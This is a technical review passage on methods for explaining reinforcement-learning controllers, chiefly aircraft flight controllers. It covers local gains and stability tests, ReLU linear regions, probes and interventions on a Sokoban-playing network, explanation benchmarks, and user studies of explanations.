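This test avoids one ambiguity of attribution, where the sign of the pitch rate's contribution depended on which signals counted as inputs. $K$ measures the response to the actual pitch rate while the request stays fixed, and that gain is the same whichever signals count as inputs.

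IDHP computes $F+GK$ at every step because it is the last bracket in the critic's learning rule, so an engineer could follow its eigenvalues during flight with almost no extra computation. The derivatives would also give the slopes that van Zijl recovered with SHAP, including when the weights changed too fast for his method. *Online Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tracks the eigenvalues for a simulated hang glider that is unstable without control. During learning, they passed through both stable and unstable regions before settling at stable values. A controller that learns online may therefore be unstable for part of the flight even if it ends up stable.

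The test is only as good as the estimates of $F$ and $G$. If $G$ comes out inverted, as in two of the Citation flight tests, the eigenvalues will be wrong too. Stable eigenvalues at every step also don't guarantee stability while the gains are changing. Consider two closed-loop matrices:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Two local control laws can each bring any deviation to zero within two steps when used alone, yet make it grow when they alternate. For example, a deviation of $(1,0)$ can become $(0,2)$ and then $(4,0)$. Real gains rarely change this abruptly, and sufficiently slow changes are harmless.

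*Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses the derivative of a SAC policy to argue that the loop is stable near the target. The argument relies on the assumption that the learned gains are close to the optimal ones. For a finished actor, it is safer to compute the gains and check them.

### When a local gain misleads

An actor with a single tanh neuron shows how the gain depends on the state. Let $x$ be how far the pitch rate exceeds the request, in degrees per second, and let the actor command this much nose-down elevator, in degrees:

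$$u = 5\tanh(0.36\,x), \qquad \frac{du}{dx} = 1.8\left[1-\left(\frac{u}{5}\right)^2\right]$$

At $x=0$ the gain is 1.8, the same as in Neumark's conventional controller, and the command cannot exceed 5 degrees. Suppose the aircraft is naturally unstable, so that $x_{t+1} = 1.02\,x_t - 0.05\,u_t$. The growth factor in the table is $1.02 - 0.05\,du/dx$, the one-dimensional version of $F+GK$.

| Deviation | Command | Gain | Growth factor | Next deviation |
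|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.930 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.08 | 1.12 | 0.964 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 4.73 | 0.19 | 1.011 | 4.86 |
| 13 | 5.00 | 0.001 | 1.020 | 13.01 |

A deviation of 5 shrinks to 4.86 even though the growth factor there is above 1, because the factor describes only what happens to a small *extra* deviation, for example from a gust. It tests stability only at a state where the aircraft can remain, which here is $x=0$. The test correctly shows that small deviations from that state die out, but it does not show that the controller loses control of the aircraft beyond about 12.5 degrees per second, where full elevator can no longer overcome the natural growth. A PID controller with the same elevator limit would fail there too.

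### Delay, and a drone that oscillated

A stable loop can still be close to instability. Engineers measure the distance with margins, such as how much the gain or the delay could increase before the loop became unstable. If a controller corrects a deviation at a rate $k$ but acts on measurements that are $\tau$ seconds old, then in the simplest case

$$\dot{x}(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau) \quad\text{is stable only if}\quad k\tau < \frac{\pi}{2}$$

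With $k = 10$ per second, the longest tolerable delay is 0.157 seconds. A more aggressive controller tolerates less.

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, computed how much delay 27 networks could tolerate when controlling a simulated quadcopter in a vertical plane. The networks were trained to imitate optimal commands rather than by actor-critic methods, but the same analysis applies to an actor. All 27 were stable at hover. The three networks with one hidden layer tolerated delays of 0.134 to 0.140 seconds, while the deeper ones tolerated only 0.022 to 0.091 seconds. However, the shallow networks had about five times the imitation error of the best deep ones. Among the deep networks, size and delay tolerance had no clear relation. An engineer who chose the most accurate network without computing its delay tolerance could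 easily pick one that fails with a few hundredths of a second of delay.

Izzo and colleagues also expressed the final state of a 4-metre sideways move as a seventh-order polynomial in the starting state. The quadcopter reached hover from any starting state within about 0.1 units of the planned one. This analysis covers more than a single operating point, but only states near one manoeuvre.

Delay also caused problems on a real aircraft. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a SAC actor in simulation and flew it on a small flying-wing drone. Early versions oscillated so badly that the team had to halve the actor's commands to keep the drone in the air. Training with a delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 10 almost eliminated the oscillation. The final controller performed about as well as a standard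 PID autopilot, apart from a lasting error in roll and pitch. One version could fly after only three minutes of simulated experience.

The team then differentiated the actor at level flight and compared its gains with the autopilot's.

| Response | Learned actor | PID autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator to pitch error | −3.320 | −1.081 |
| Elevator to pitch rate | 0.223 | 0.031 |
| Elevator to accumulated pitch error | 0.006 | −0.052 |
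| Aileron to roll error | 1.268 | 1.630 |
| Aileron to roll rate | −0.008 | −0.024 |
| Aileron to accumulated roll error | −0.005 | 0.052 |

The actor reacts more strongly to pitch errors than the autopilot does but also damps the motion more, which fits its smaller oscillations in flight. It corrects larger accumulated errors in the right direction, but its local gains for accumulated error have the opposite sign from the autopilot's because the response curve is roughly cubic, with a small reversed region around level flight. A reader relying on those gains alone would wrongly conclude that the actor makes lasting errors worse, so Bøhn and colleagues recommend fitting a line over a wider range for these inputs.

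The other rows need care as well. The actor receives the pitch angle as a separate input, so when the drone pitches up, both that input and the error change, and the table includes only the error's effect. The actor also receives its own previous commands, which had more influence than any other input. If a fraction $\rho$ of the last command carries over into the next one, a lasting error eventually produces a response of

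$$\frac{k}{1-\rho}$$

which is twice the listed gain $k$ when $\rho = 0.5$. Bøhn and colleagues acknowledge that the accumulated errors and past measurements limit what the comparison can show.

The standard autopilot moves the control surfaces less at high speed. When the airspeed input was varied, the learned actor shifted its trim setting but did not scale its responses. A designer would want to know this before flying the actor at speeds outside its training range.

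An actor that is too complicated to differentiate by hand can still be tested experimentally. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) describes linear theory as hard to apply to its neural autopilot, so it finds the gain and delay margins numerically in simulation. Designers can also enforce margins during training. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), training alternates between reinforcement-learning steps and steps that restore the required margins.

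### Exactly linear regions

Many actors use ReLU neurons, for which the local law is not an approximation. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the command is exactly

$$u = W_r\,s + b_r$$

To find $W_r$, the engineer sets the outgoing weights of every inactive neuron to zero and multiplies the weight matrices together. All the states with the same active neurons form a region $r$ with one control law. For example, the toy controller $u = \max(0,\,e+1) - \max(0,\,e)$ has three regions. The command is 0 when $e$ is below −1, $e+1$ between −1 and 0, and 1 above 0. (Verification tools exploit the same structure.)

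At a border between regions, one neuron switches. In a network with one hidden layer, the gains then change by

$$\Delta K = \pm\, v_j w_j^\top$$

where $w_j$ and $v_j$ are the weights into and out of neuron $j$. The command itself does not jump. If the network has many neurons and no single one dominates, neighboring regions have similar gains.

Training seems to adjust the control laws a network starts with more than it adds new ones. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training creates many small regions along the states a controller visits most, which would allow finer control. They trained PPO actors of 32 to 192 neurons on four simulated robots, recorded the path of each fully trained robot through its state space, and counted the actor's region borders along that path at each stage of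 training. The count rose by only about 50 percent. It depended mainly on the number of neurons and only slightly on the number of layers, and paths produced by random actions crossed borders at a similar rate. Results for critics were similar.

Cohan and colleagues also trained networks to copy the finished actors. The copies earned similar rewards but crossed far fewer region borders, although they also started from different random weights. The number of regions is thus a poor measure of a strategy's complexity. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which two gains describe the behavior of a 500-neuron controller for a system with one state variable.

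In other cases the regions matter. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) describes a learned pendulum controller that is equivalent to a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The controller uses different control laws in different regions to swing the pendulum up and then balance it, which no single linear law could do.

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) converts a ReLU actor into an if-then-else program with one linear law per branch. The conversion is exact, but the full program is exponentially larger than the network, and the paper's pendulum program came from an actor with a single hidden neuron. For a larger actor, an engineer can list only the linear regions that recorded flights pass through and group those with similar gains. If a few groups cover normal flight and the simulated failures, they are good candidates for a readable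 controller.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proves the converse, that a ReLU network can exactly represent any continuous controller made of finitely many linear laws. A ReLU actor can only approximate a gain schedule that interpolates with airspeed, because multiplying the error by a gain that varies with airspeed does not give a piecewise linear law.

### What the actor and the critic encode

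When the inputs are camera images, a table of gains has a column for every pixel and explains very little. A better question is what information the network extracts. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for PPO and two related algorithms on 16 video games with many levels each. They compared agents whose actor and critic share most of a network with agents that have two separate networks. Their measure was mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

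$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

$H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, and $I$ is zero if the quantities are unrelated. The table shows how the information in the PPO networks' internal values changed when the actor and critic were separated.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| The future return | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two moments | +23% | −48% |
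| Whether two moments were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

For example, an agent might inspect parts on an assembly line and accept or reject each one. The actor only has to detect whether the current part is defective. The critic needs the number of parts left, because that determines the future reward. In the games, separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

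So an engineer who finds a good internal model of the aircraft's motion in the critic can't assume that the actor has one too. The actor's 37 percent increase in information about the return is more surprising, because nothing trained the separate actor to predict returns. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the data: the critic influences which actions the algorithm reinforces, and the agent reached situations that contained more information about the return. The share of this information that the actor extracted hardly changed. In some cases, an extra training task for the critic made the agent perform worse by biasing its experience in this way. The study did not cover SAC or IDHP.

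### A plan inside an actor

Most actors compute a command without forecasting anything, but training can produce one that forecasts. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has three layers with memory and runs them three times before each move. Each position in its memory corresponds to a square on the board. The network is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of how moves change the game.

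In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan using linear probes, which are small linear classifiers trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal values. For each square, the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next enter it or push a box off it, if ever. Probes with only 160 parameters did far better than probes that received the board itself, so the network must have computed most of this information. The predicted moves formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute.

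To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers changed them. Each class $k$ of a probe has a direction $w_k$ in the network's internal values $g$, and they added it at chosen squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The intervention was meant to make the agent take a long route instead of the obvious short one in levels designed for the test. It succeeded in 90 to 99 percent of attempts for the agent's route, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 percent for a box's route. Interventions using random directions of similar size succeeded in 4 to 34 percent. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that changing the plan changes the behavior.

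In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network's plan predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute. In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to individual parts of the network. They labelled the 96 channels of its memory by hand, each of which holds one value for every square, and classified 59 as storing planned routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels, to match the size of the other set, still lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

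The weights between these channels explain how the plan forms:

1. The network marks possible first moves next to boxes and last moves next to targets.
2. Its weights extend each route by a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

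Multiplying the weights for route extension by 1.4 let the network solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had been trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The main parts of this mechanism also appeared in four other networks trained from different random weights.

Directly changing the box channels altered the agent's move as intended in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for a probe. For the agent channels, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, but the strength of a route in the network doesn't depend on its length. The agent prefers short routes because they connect first. The researchers were able to use this to make it take a longer route, which someone who assumed that the network weighs routes by their reward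 would not have predicted.

### Small flight controllers and large vision models

These methods add little for an actor like van Zijl's, whose task requires almost no planning ahead and whose gains are easier to interpret than its internal values. A probe could also mislead. In level flight, the angle of attack depends on airspeed, so a probe could estimate airspeed from the actor's internal values even if the actor never computed it.

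Controllers with memory are more promising. *RAPTOR* (2025) presents a single policy that flies many different quadrotors. In tests with 1,000 simulated quadrotors, a linear probe on the policy's memory recovered information about the dynamics of the one it was flying, and the estimate improved during flight. This is good evidence that probing works on flight controllers. The next step would be to change the estimate, as Bush and colleagues changed the plan, and check whether the policy's gains change as a different quadrotor would require. An engineer could run the same test on one of Neumark's controllers with memory, using a probe for the elevator's effectiveness.

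Large vision-based robot policies have the opposite problem, because there is far too much to label by hand. They take in camera images and written instructions, and a single internal number rarely has one meaning. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains this by superposition. A layer represents more quantities than it has numbers, so each number mixes several quantities and each quantity is spread over several numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. This second network rewrites the layer's $d$ numbers $x$ as a longer list $f(x)$, almost all of it zero, from which it can rebuild the original. A typical training objective is

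$$\min\;\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active. Researchers then look for a meaning for each entry, such as the movement of the gripper, and test it by steering, which means holding the entry at a high value while the policy runs.

According to *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), there was still relatively little work of this kind on robots. Results can also be hard to compare because researchers use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, entries of a sparse autoencoder and parts of a circuit.

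Like SHAP, steering can test the network in a state that never occurs in operation, here because an entry is set to a very high value. If a robot then drops an object, the result does not necessarily show what normally makes it let go. Smaller changes, within the range that the entry takes in recorded runs, give a fairer test. Tests of a controller should also run long enough in the closed loop to show whether later commands cancel the effect.

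## How the methods compare

Researchers have mostly tested explanation methods one at a time and on different machines, so the table below combines results from many studies. Its last column is based on reasoning about each person's task, because most of the user studies described later recruited students or online workers.

| Method | What it explains | Retraining | Continuous commands | Learning in flight | Computing cost | How to check it | Audience |
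|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | One output of the actor or critic | No | Yes | One version of the weights at a time | From 1 backward pass to about 51,000 network runs per command | Change the input and rerun the network | Designer, investigator |
| Local gains | Actor and, with an aircraft model, the closed loop | No | Yes | Yes, if recomputed after each update | About one backward pass per control surface | Apply small disturbances in simulation | Designer, certifier |
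| Reward decomposition | Critic | Yes, or a separate predictor trained afterward | Yes, with a chosen command for comparison | Possible for IDHP, but untested | Up to three times the training time | Compare each part with simulated returns, and the critic's best command with the actor's | Designer, traffic controller |
| Paired simulations | Behavior | No | Yes | Yes, if the simulated controller keeps learning | Two simulated flights per question | Compare the simulator with recorded flights | Certifier, investigator |
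| Summary of key moments | Behavior | No | Yes, but moments are harder to score | Goes out of date | One score per recorded state | Search the recordings for moments it missed | Pilot, operator |
| Surrogate tree | Actor | No | Yes, with linear laws in the tree | Goes out of date | High to build, very low to use | Measure agreement on flights the network controls | Designer, investigator |
| Readable policy instead of a network | The controller itself | Yes | Yes | Only if its gains can adapt | High to train, very low in flight | Nothing to match, so test how it flies | Designer, certifier, investigator |
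| Probes and interventions | Values inside either network | No | Yes | Probes may go out of date | High, mostly for labelled data | Change the internal value and watch the behavior | Designer |

The checks differ because faithfulness means different things for different methods. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures the fidelity of a readable policy as its distance from an unreadable one. This measure suits a readable policy that serves as a surrogate for the network, but not one that replaces it. *ReShap* (2026) builds a surrogate from the states the network visits, each labeled with the network's action, and measures how well the surrogate and the network agree. This test is sensible, but good agreement in normal flight is weak evidence that the two will agree when a rudder jams.

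### Benchmarks of explanation quality

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attribution methods on six games and simple control tasks, all with a short list of possible actions. It used two kinds of faithfulness score. Masking scores count how often the agent still chooses the same action after some inputs are set to zero. Masking inputs that a method ranks as important should change the action often, and masking unimportant ones should rarely change it. Noise scores measure how much the network's output changes when small random errors are added to the inputs.

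Which method ranked best depended on whether the methods were compared by masking scores or noise scores. TabularSHAP, the team's own method, fits a set of decision trees to the agent's recorded actions and computes Shapley values for the trees. On the four tasks without images, it came first on seven of the eight masking scores but only one of the eight noise scores. On cart-pole, it came first on both masking scores but fifth and sixth out of seven on the noise scores.

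Xiong and colleagues blame the imprecision of random noise, but a linear controller suggests a simpler reason. If an input has the value $x_i$ and the gain $k_i$, the average change in the command is

$$|k_i\,x_i| \ \text{ for masking}, \qquad \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\sigma\,|k_i| \ \text{ for noise with standard deviation } \sigma$$

Suppose the pitch-rate error is 0.1 degrees per second with a gain of 2, and the pitch angle is 4 degrees with a gain of 0.5. Masking the error changes the command by 0.2 degrees and masking the pitch angle changes it by 2 degrees, so the pitch angle looks more important. Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to the error changes the command by 0.16 degrees on average, compared with 0.04 degrees for the pitch angle, so the error looks more important. Both rankings are correct, but no single ranking can score well on both the masking and noise tests.

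The choice of score therefore depends on the question. Noise scores suit questions about sensor noise and work directly for a continuous elevator command. Masking is closer to the loss of a sensor, but zero is a poor replacement value for a flight controller because a pitch-rate error of zero means perfect tracking. For continuous commands, masking also requires the engineer to decide how close two commands must be to count as the same.

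The comparison is also slightly biased against two of the seven methods. The benchmark ranks inputs both by their signed contributions and by absolute size, and keeps the better result. These two methods produce only positive values, so their two rankings are identical.

DeepSHAP or integrated gradients gave the most stable explanations on five of the six tasks, meaning their explanations changed least when the input changed slightly. With eight inputs, every method took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation. That is fast enough for an investigator, but a controller running at 100 steps per second would issue up to 15 commands in that time. With 520 inputs, two methods took about ten seconds.

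The paper's most persuasive result, though only one case, is that attribution led engineers to a specific bug they could fix. In a fighting game made by NetEase, the computer-controlled fighters attacked twice before using a special move that experts use after one attack. Attribution showed that they held back because the input for the move's availability was zero. Engineers found and fixed a bug in the game's interface, and the fighters then learned the expert sequence.

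*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such repairs into a benchmark called EvalXRL. The researchers would deliberately break a controller, then give an AI coding agent the code and one explanation method. The agent could query the controller as often as its budget allowed, form hypotheses and retrain. The score would be the repaired controller's performance, so a plausible explanation that didn't help the repair would not raise it.

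Control engineers would recognize some of the planned faults. In one, a data center's cooling controller has a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high. In another, the controller was trained on summer weather but has to work in winter. The August 2026 paper presents the design without results.

The most important feature of Rachum and colleagues' evaluation may be the control group, in which the coding agent gets no explanation method. They cite an earlier benchmark for language models in which none of the explanation methods did better than giving no explanation. They also acknowledge that a method that helps an AI coding agent may not help a person.

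### What people understood and what they thought they understood

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that only 16 of the 74 papers in one survey included a user study. Many user studies ask only how satisfied or confident people feel. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should also measure what an explanation enables people to do, such as predict an agent's next action or identify its goal.

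Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people who had no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simplified strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of four objects to attack. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the decomposed reward for each action, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing the answer and any explanation. Afterwards they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

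People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. The reported statistics imply that the explanations account for about 12 percent of the variation in these two groups' scores. Across all participants, reward bars accounted for about 5 percent and saliency maps for about 2 percent, and the saliency result could easily be due to chance.

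No group predicted the agent's actions best overall. On three decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. Seeing both explanations also added more time than expected from the two combined, and some participants complained of having too much to take in. On two decisions where the agent acted counterintuitively, no group did better than guessing. So people can get better at describing an agent without getting better at predicting what it will do.

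The reward bars did help some people find a fault in the agent, which predicted large penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Anderson and colleagues traced the fault to random exploration during training, which also distorts drSARSA's values.

Reward decomposition did well again in two online experiments in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022). One used a driving simulator with 127 participants, and the other used the game Pacman with 159. Participants had to work out which rewards each agent preferred. Some saw decomposed rewards and others did not, and the moments they saw were chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random.

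Decomposed rewards produced more correct answers in both experiments, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman. Combining them was no better overall than decomposition alone. It may have helped with a driving agent whose two main priorities were close:

| Moments shown | Without decomposed rewards | With decomposed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% correct | 44% correct |
| Chosen by HIGHLIGHTS | 26% correct | 55% correct |

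The groups were small, so the difference between 44 and 55 percent could be due to chance. People who saw decomposed rewards gave better answers than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they did not report more confidence or satisfaction.

The task favored decomposition, as Septon and colleagues admit, because the bars show almost exactly what the participants had to find out. They also used HRA, whose values tend to be too optimistic, so the bars explain the agent's choices better than they predict its results.

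Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation with 100 online participants. They trained Pacman agents to pursue four goals, including losing a life quickly. Each participant saw a game state with an explanation and picked the agent's goal, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | Correct when "very confident" |
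|---|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar state | 53.0% | 3.56 | 60.3% |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 35.5% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 24.4% |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, but with it they identified the agent's goal at close to chance accuracy. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. The figures in the last column are less certain than the others because each comes from only 31 to 58 answers. The test also favors explanations of future behavior, since a goal is about the future. Towers helped develop three of the four methods, including the two most accurate.

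Explanations sometimes raise both people's accuracy and their ratings, but ratings are too unreliable to replace a test of what people can predict. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants diagnosing why an agent was failing were right 65 percent of the time with explanations and 27 percent without, and the explanations also made them more satisfied. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how several robots shared their tasks but hardly changed their ratings.

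Air traffic controllers are much closer to the people who would use these explanations at work. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. The display marked the aircraft that constrained each decision and, for Falcon, the planned routes.

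The controllers could often diagnose an agent's mistake. For example, Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that rate the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers considered the aircraft irrelevant. Falcon's plans gave the controllers more information but were harder to interpret. When an agent repeated a mistake, the controllers trusted it less.

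These findings are preliminary and include no measured effects, and neither agent used reinforcement learning. Still, they show a problem with using trust as the measure of success. An explanation that reveals poor decisions should lower trust, but that drop might look like a failure in a satisfaction survey.

A similar study of a flight controller would need a different task, because people can't choose the next action from a list when the actions are continuous. Gyevnar and Towers point out this problem and suggest offering a few options. Asking participants how the aircraft will respond to a fault would be more useful to engineers, such as whether it will hold the requested bank angle with a jammed rudder.

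### Matching the method to the controller

The best explanation method depends on the inputs, whether the network's weights change, and how far into the future the controller's objective extends. The table gives a first choice for each of four kinds of controller and separates claims that researchers have tested from those based only on reasoning.

| Controller | First choice | What tests support | What rests on reasoning |
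|---|---|---|---|
| Small rate controller that adapts in flight | Gains and eigenvalues after every update | On the simulated Citation, the actor was nearly linear at most instants | That tracking the gains would help during a real flight |
| Frozen SAC attitude controller | Gains at many flight conditions, then paired simulations of faults | Engineers extracted informative gains from a SAC actor that had flown a small drone | That the combination is enough for a business jet |
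| Vision-based landing policy | Separate perception from control, and test with altered scenes | Saliency maps misled people about game-playing agents, and a virtual target helped locate a drone's fault | That the same approach works for landing |
| Tactical or traffic agent with competing goals | Reward differences, shown with the expected trajectories | Decomposed rewards helped non-experts identify priorities | That they help professionals make better decisions |

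For the **adaptive rate controller**, gains have a practical advantage over SHAP because they need neither a background set nor a period of constant weights. An actor with four inputs and ten hidden neurons needs only about 60 multiplications to update its elevator gains, so the computer can record them at every step. The computer should also record the identified effect of the elevator, since an inverted estimate caused two of the failed Citation trials. The designer could then see whether the controller changed its response before or after a problem began. Reward decomposition adds little if the discount factor is as low as van Zijl's.

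The **SAC attitude controller** has fixed weights, so engineers can compute its gains at hundreds of combinations of speed and altitude before it flies and look for sudden changes or wrong signs. Its actor receives the current surface commands as inputs and commands *changes* in the surface positions, so the stability test has to treat the current commands as part of the state.

Gains do not explain the roll error that persists after the rudder jams, but comparing paired simulated flights with and without the jam can show how the error develops. SHAP can help identify which other inputs are worth varying.

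A **vision-based landing policy** is the hardest of the four to explain, because no pixel has a fixed meaning. The safest design uses one network to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway and a separate, small controller to fly the approach. Engineers can compare the position estimates with surveyed positions and analyse the controller through its gains. However, the controller can't use anything in the image that the position estimate leaves out.

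If a single network does everything, altered scenes are the best test. Moving the runway five metres sideways in the simulator should move the flight path by about five metres, while moving a shadow should have no effect. Saliency maps can suggest which objects to move. Some evidence suggests that altered images help people find faults. Rachum and colleagues report that in a study by Olson and colleagues, the share of non-experts who noticed that a game-playing agent could not see its own ship rose from 57 to 90 percent.

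**Traffic and tactical agents** suit reward decomposition because they usually choose from a short list of instructions and their goals conflict over several minutes. In *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hermans (2021) built reward decomposition into an agent that resolves conflicts between aircraft, with components covering loss of separation, issuing commands and deviating from the flight path.

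Controllers need to know which aircraft caused the conflict and what will happen next, but the bars don't show either. A display could mark the relevant aircraft and draw the expected trajectories for the chosen instruction and one alternative. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a related tool that lets controllers replay each conflict and see how the agent resolved it. The overload in the strategy-game study is a good reason to show only the largest one or two differences at first and the rest on request.

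Gradients are a weaker choice for these agents. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained an agent to steer an aircraft around a no-fly zone and computed how sensitive its highest value estimate was to each input. When the aircraft was near the zone, the zone's coordinates had the most influence, which they took as a sign that the agent was focusing on safety. But in the environment they describe, the zone is always in the same place, so the network could not learn what a different position would mean, and its sensitivity to the coordinates is largely arbitrary. Moving the zone a few miles and checking whether the route moves with it would show whether the agent uses the coordinates at all.
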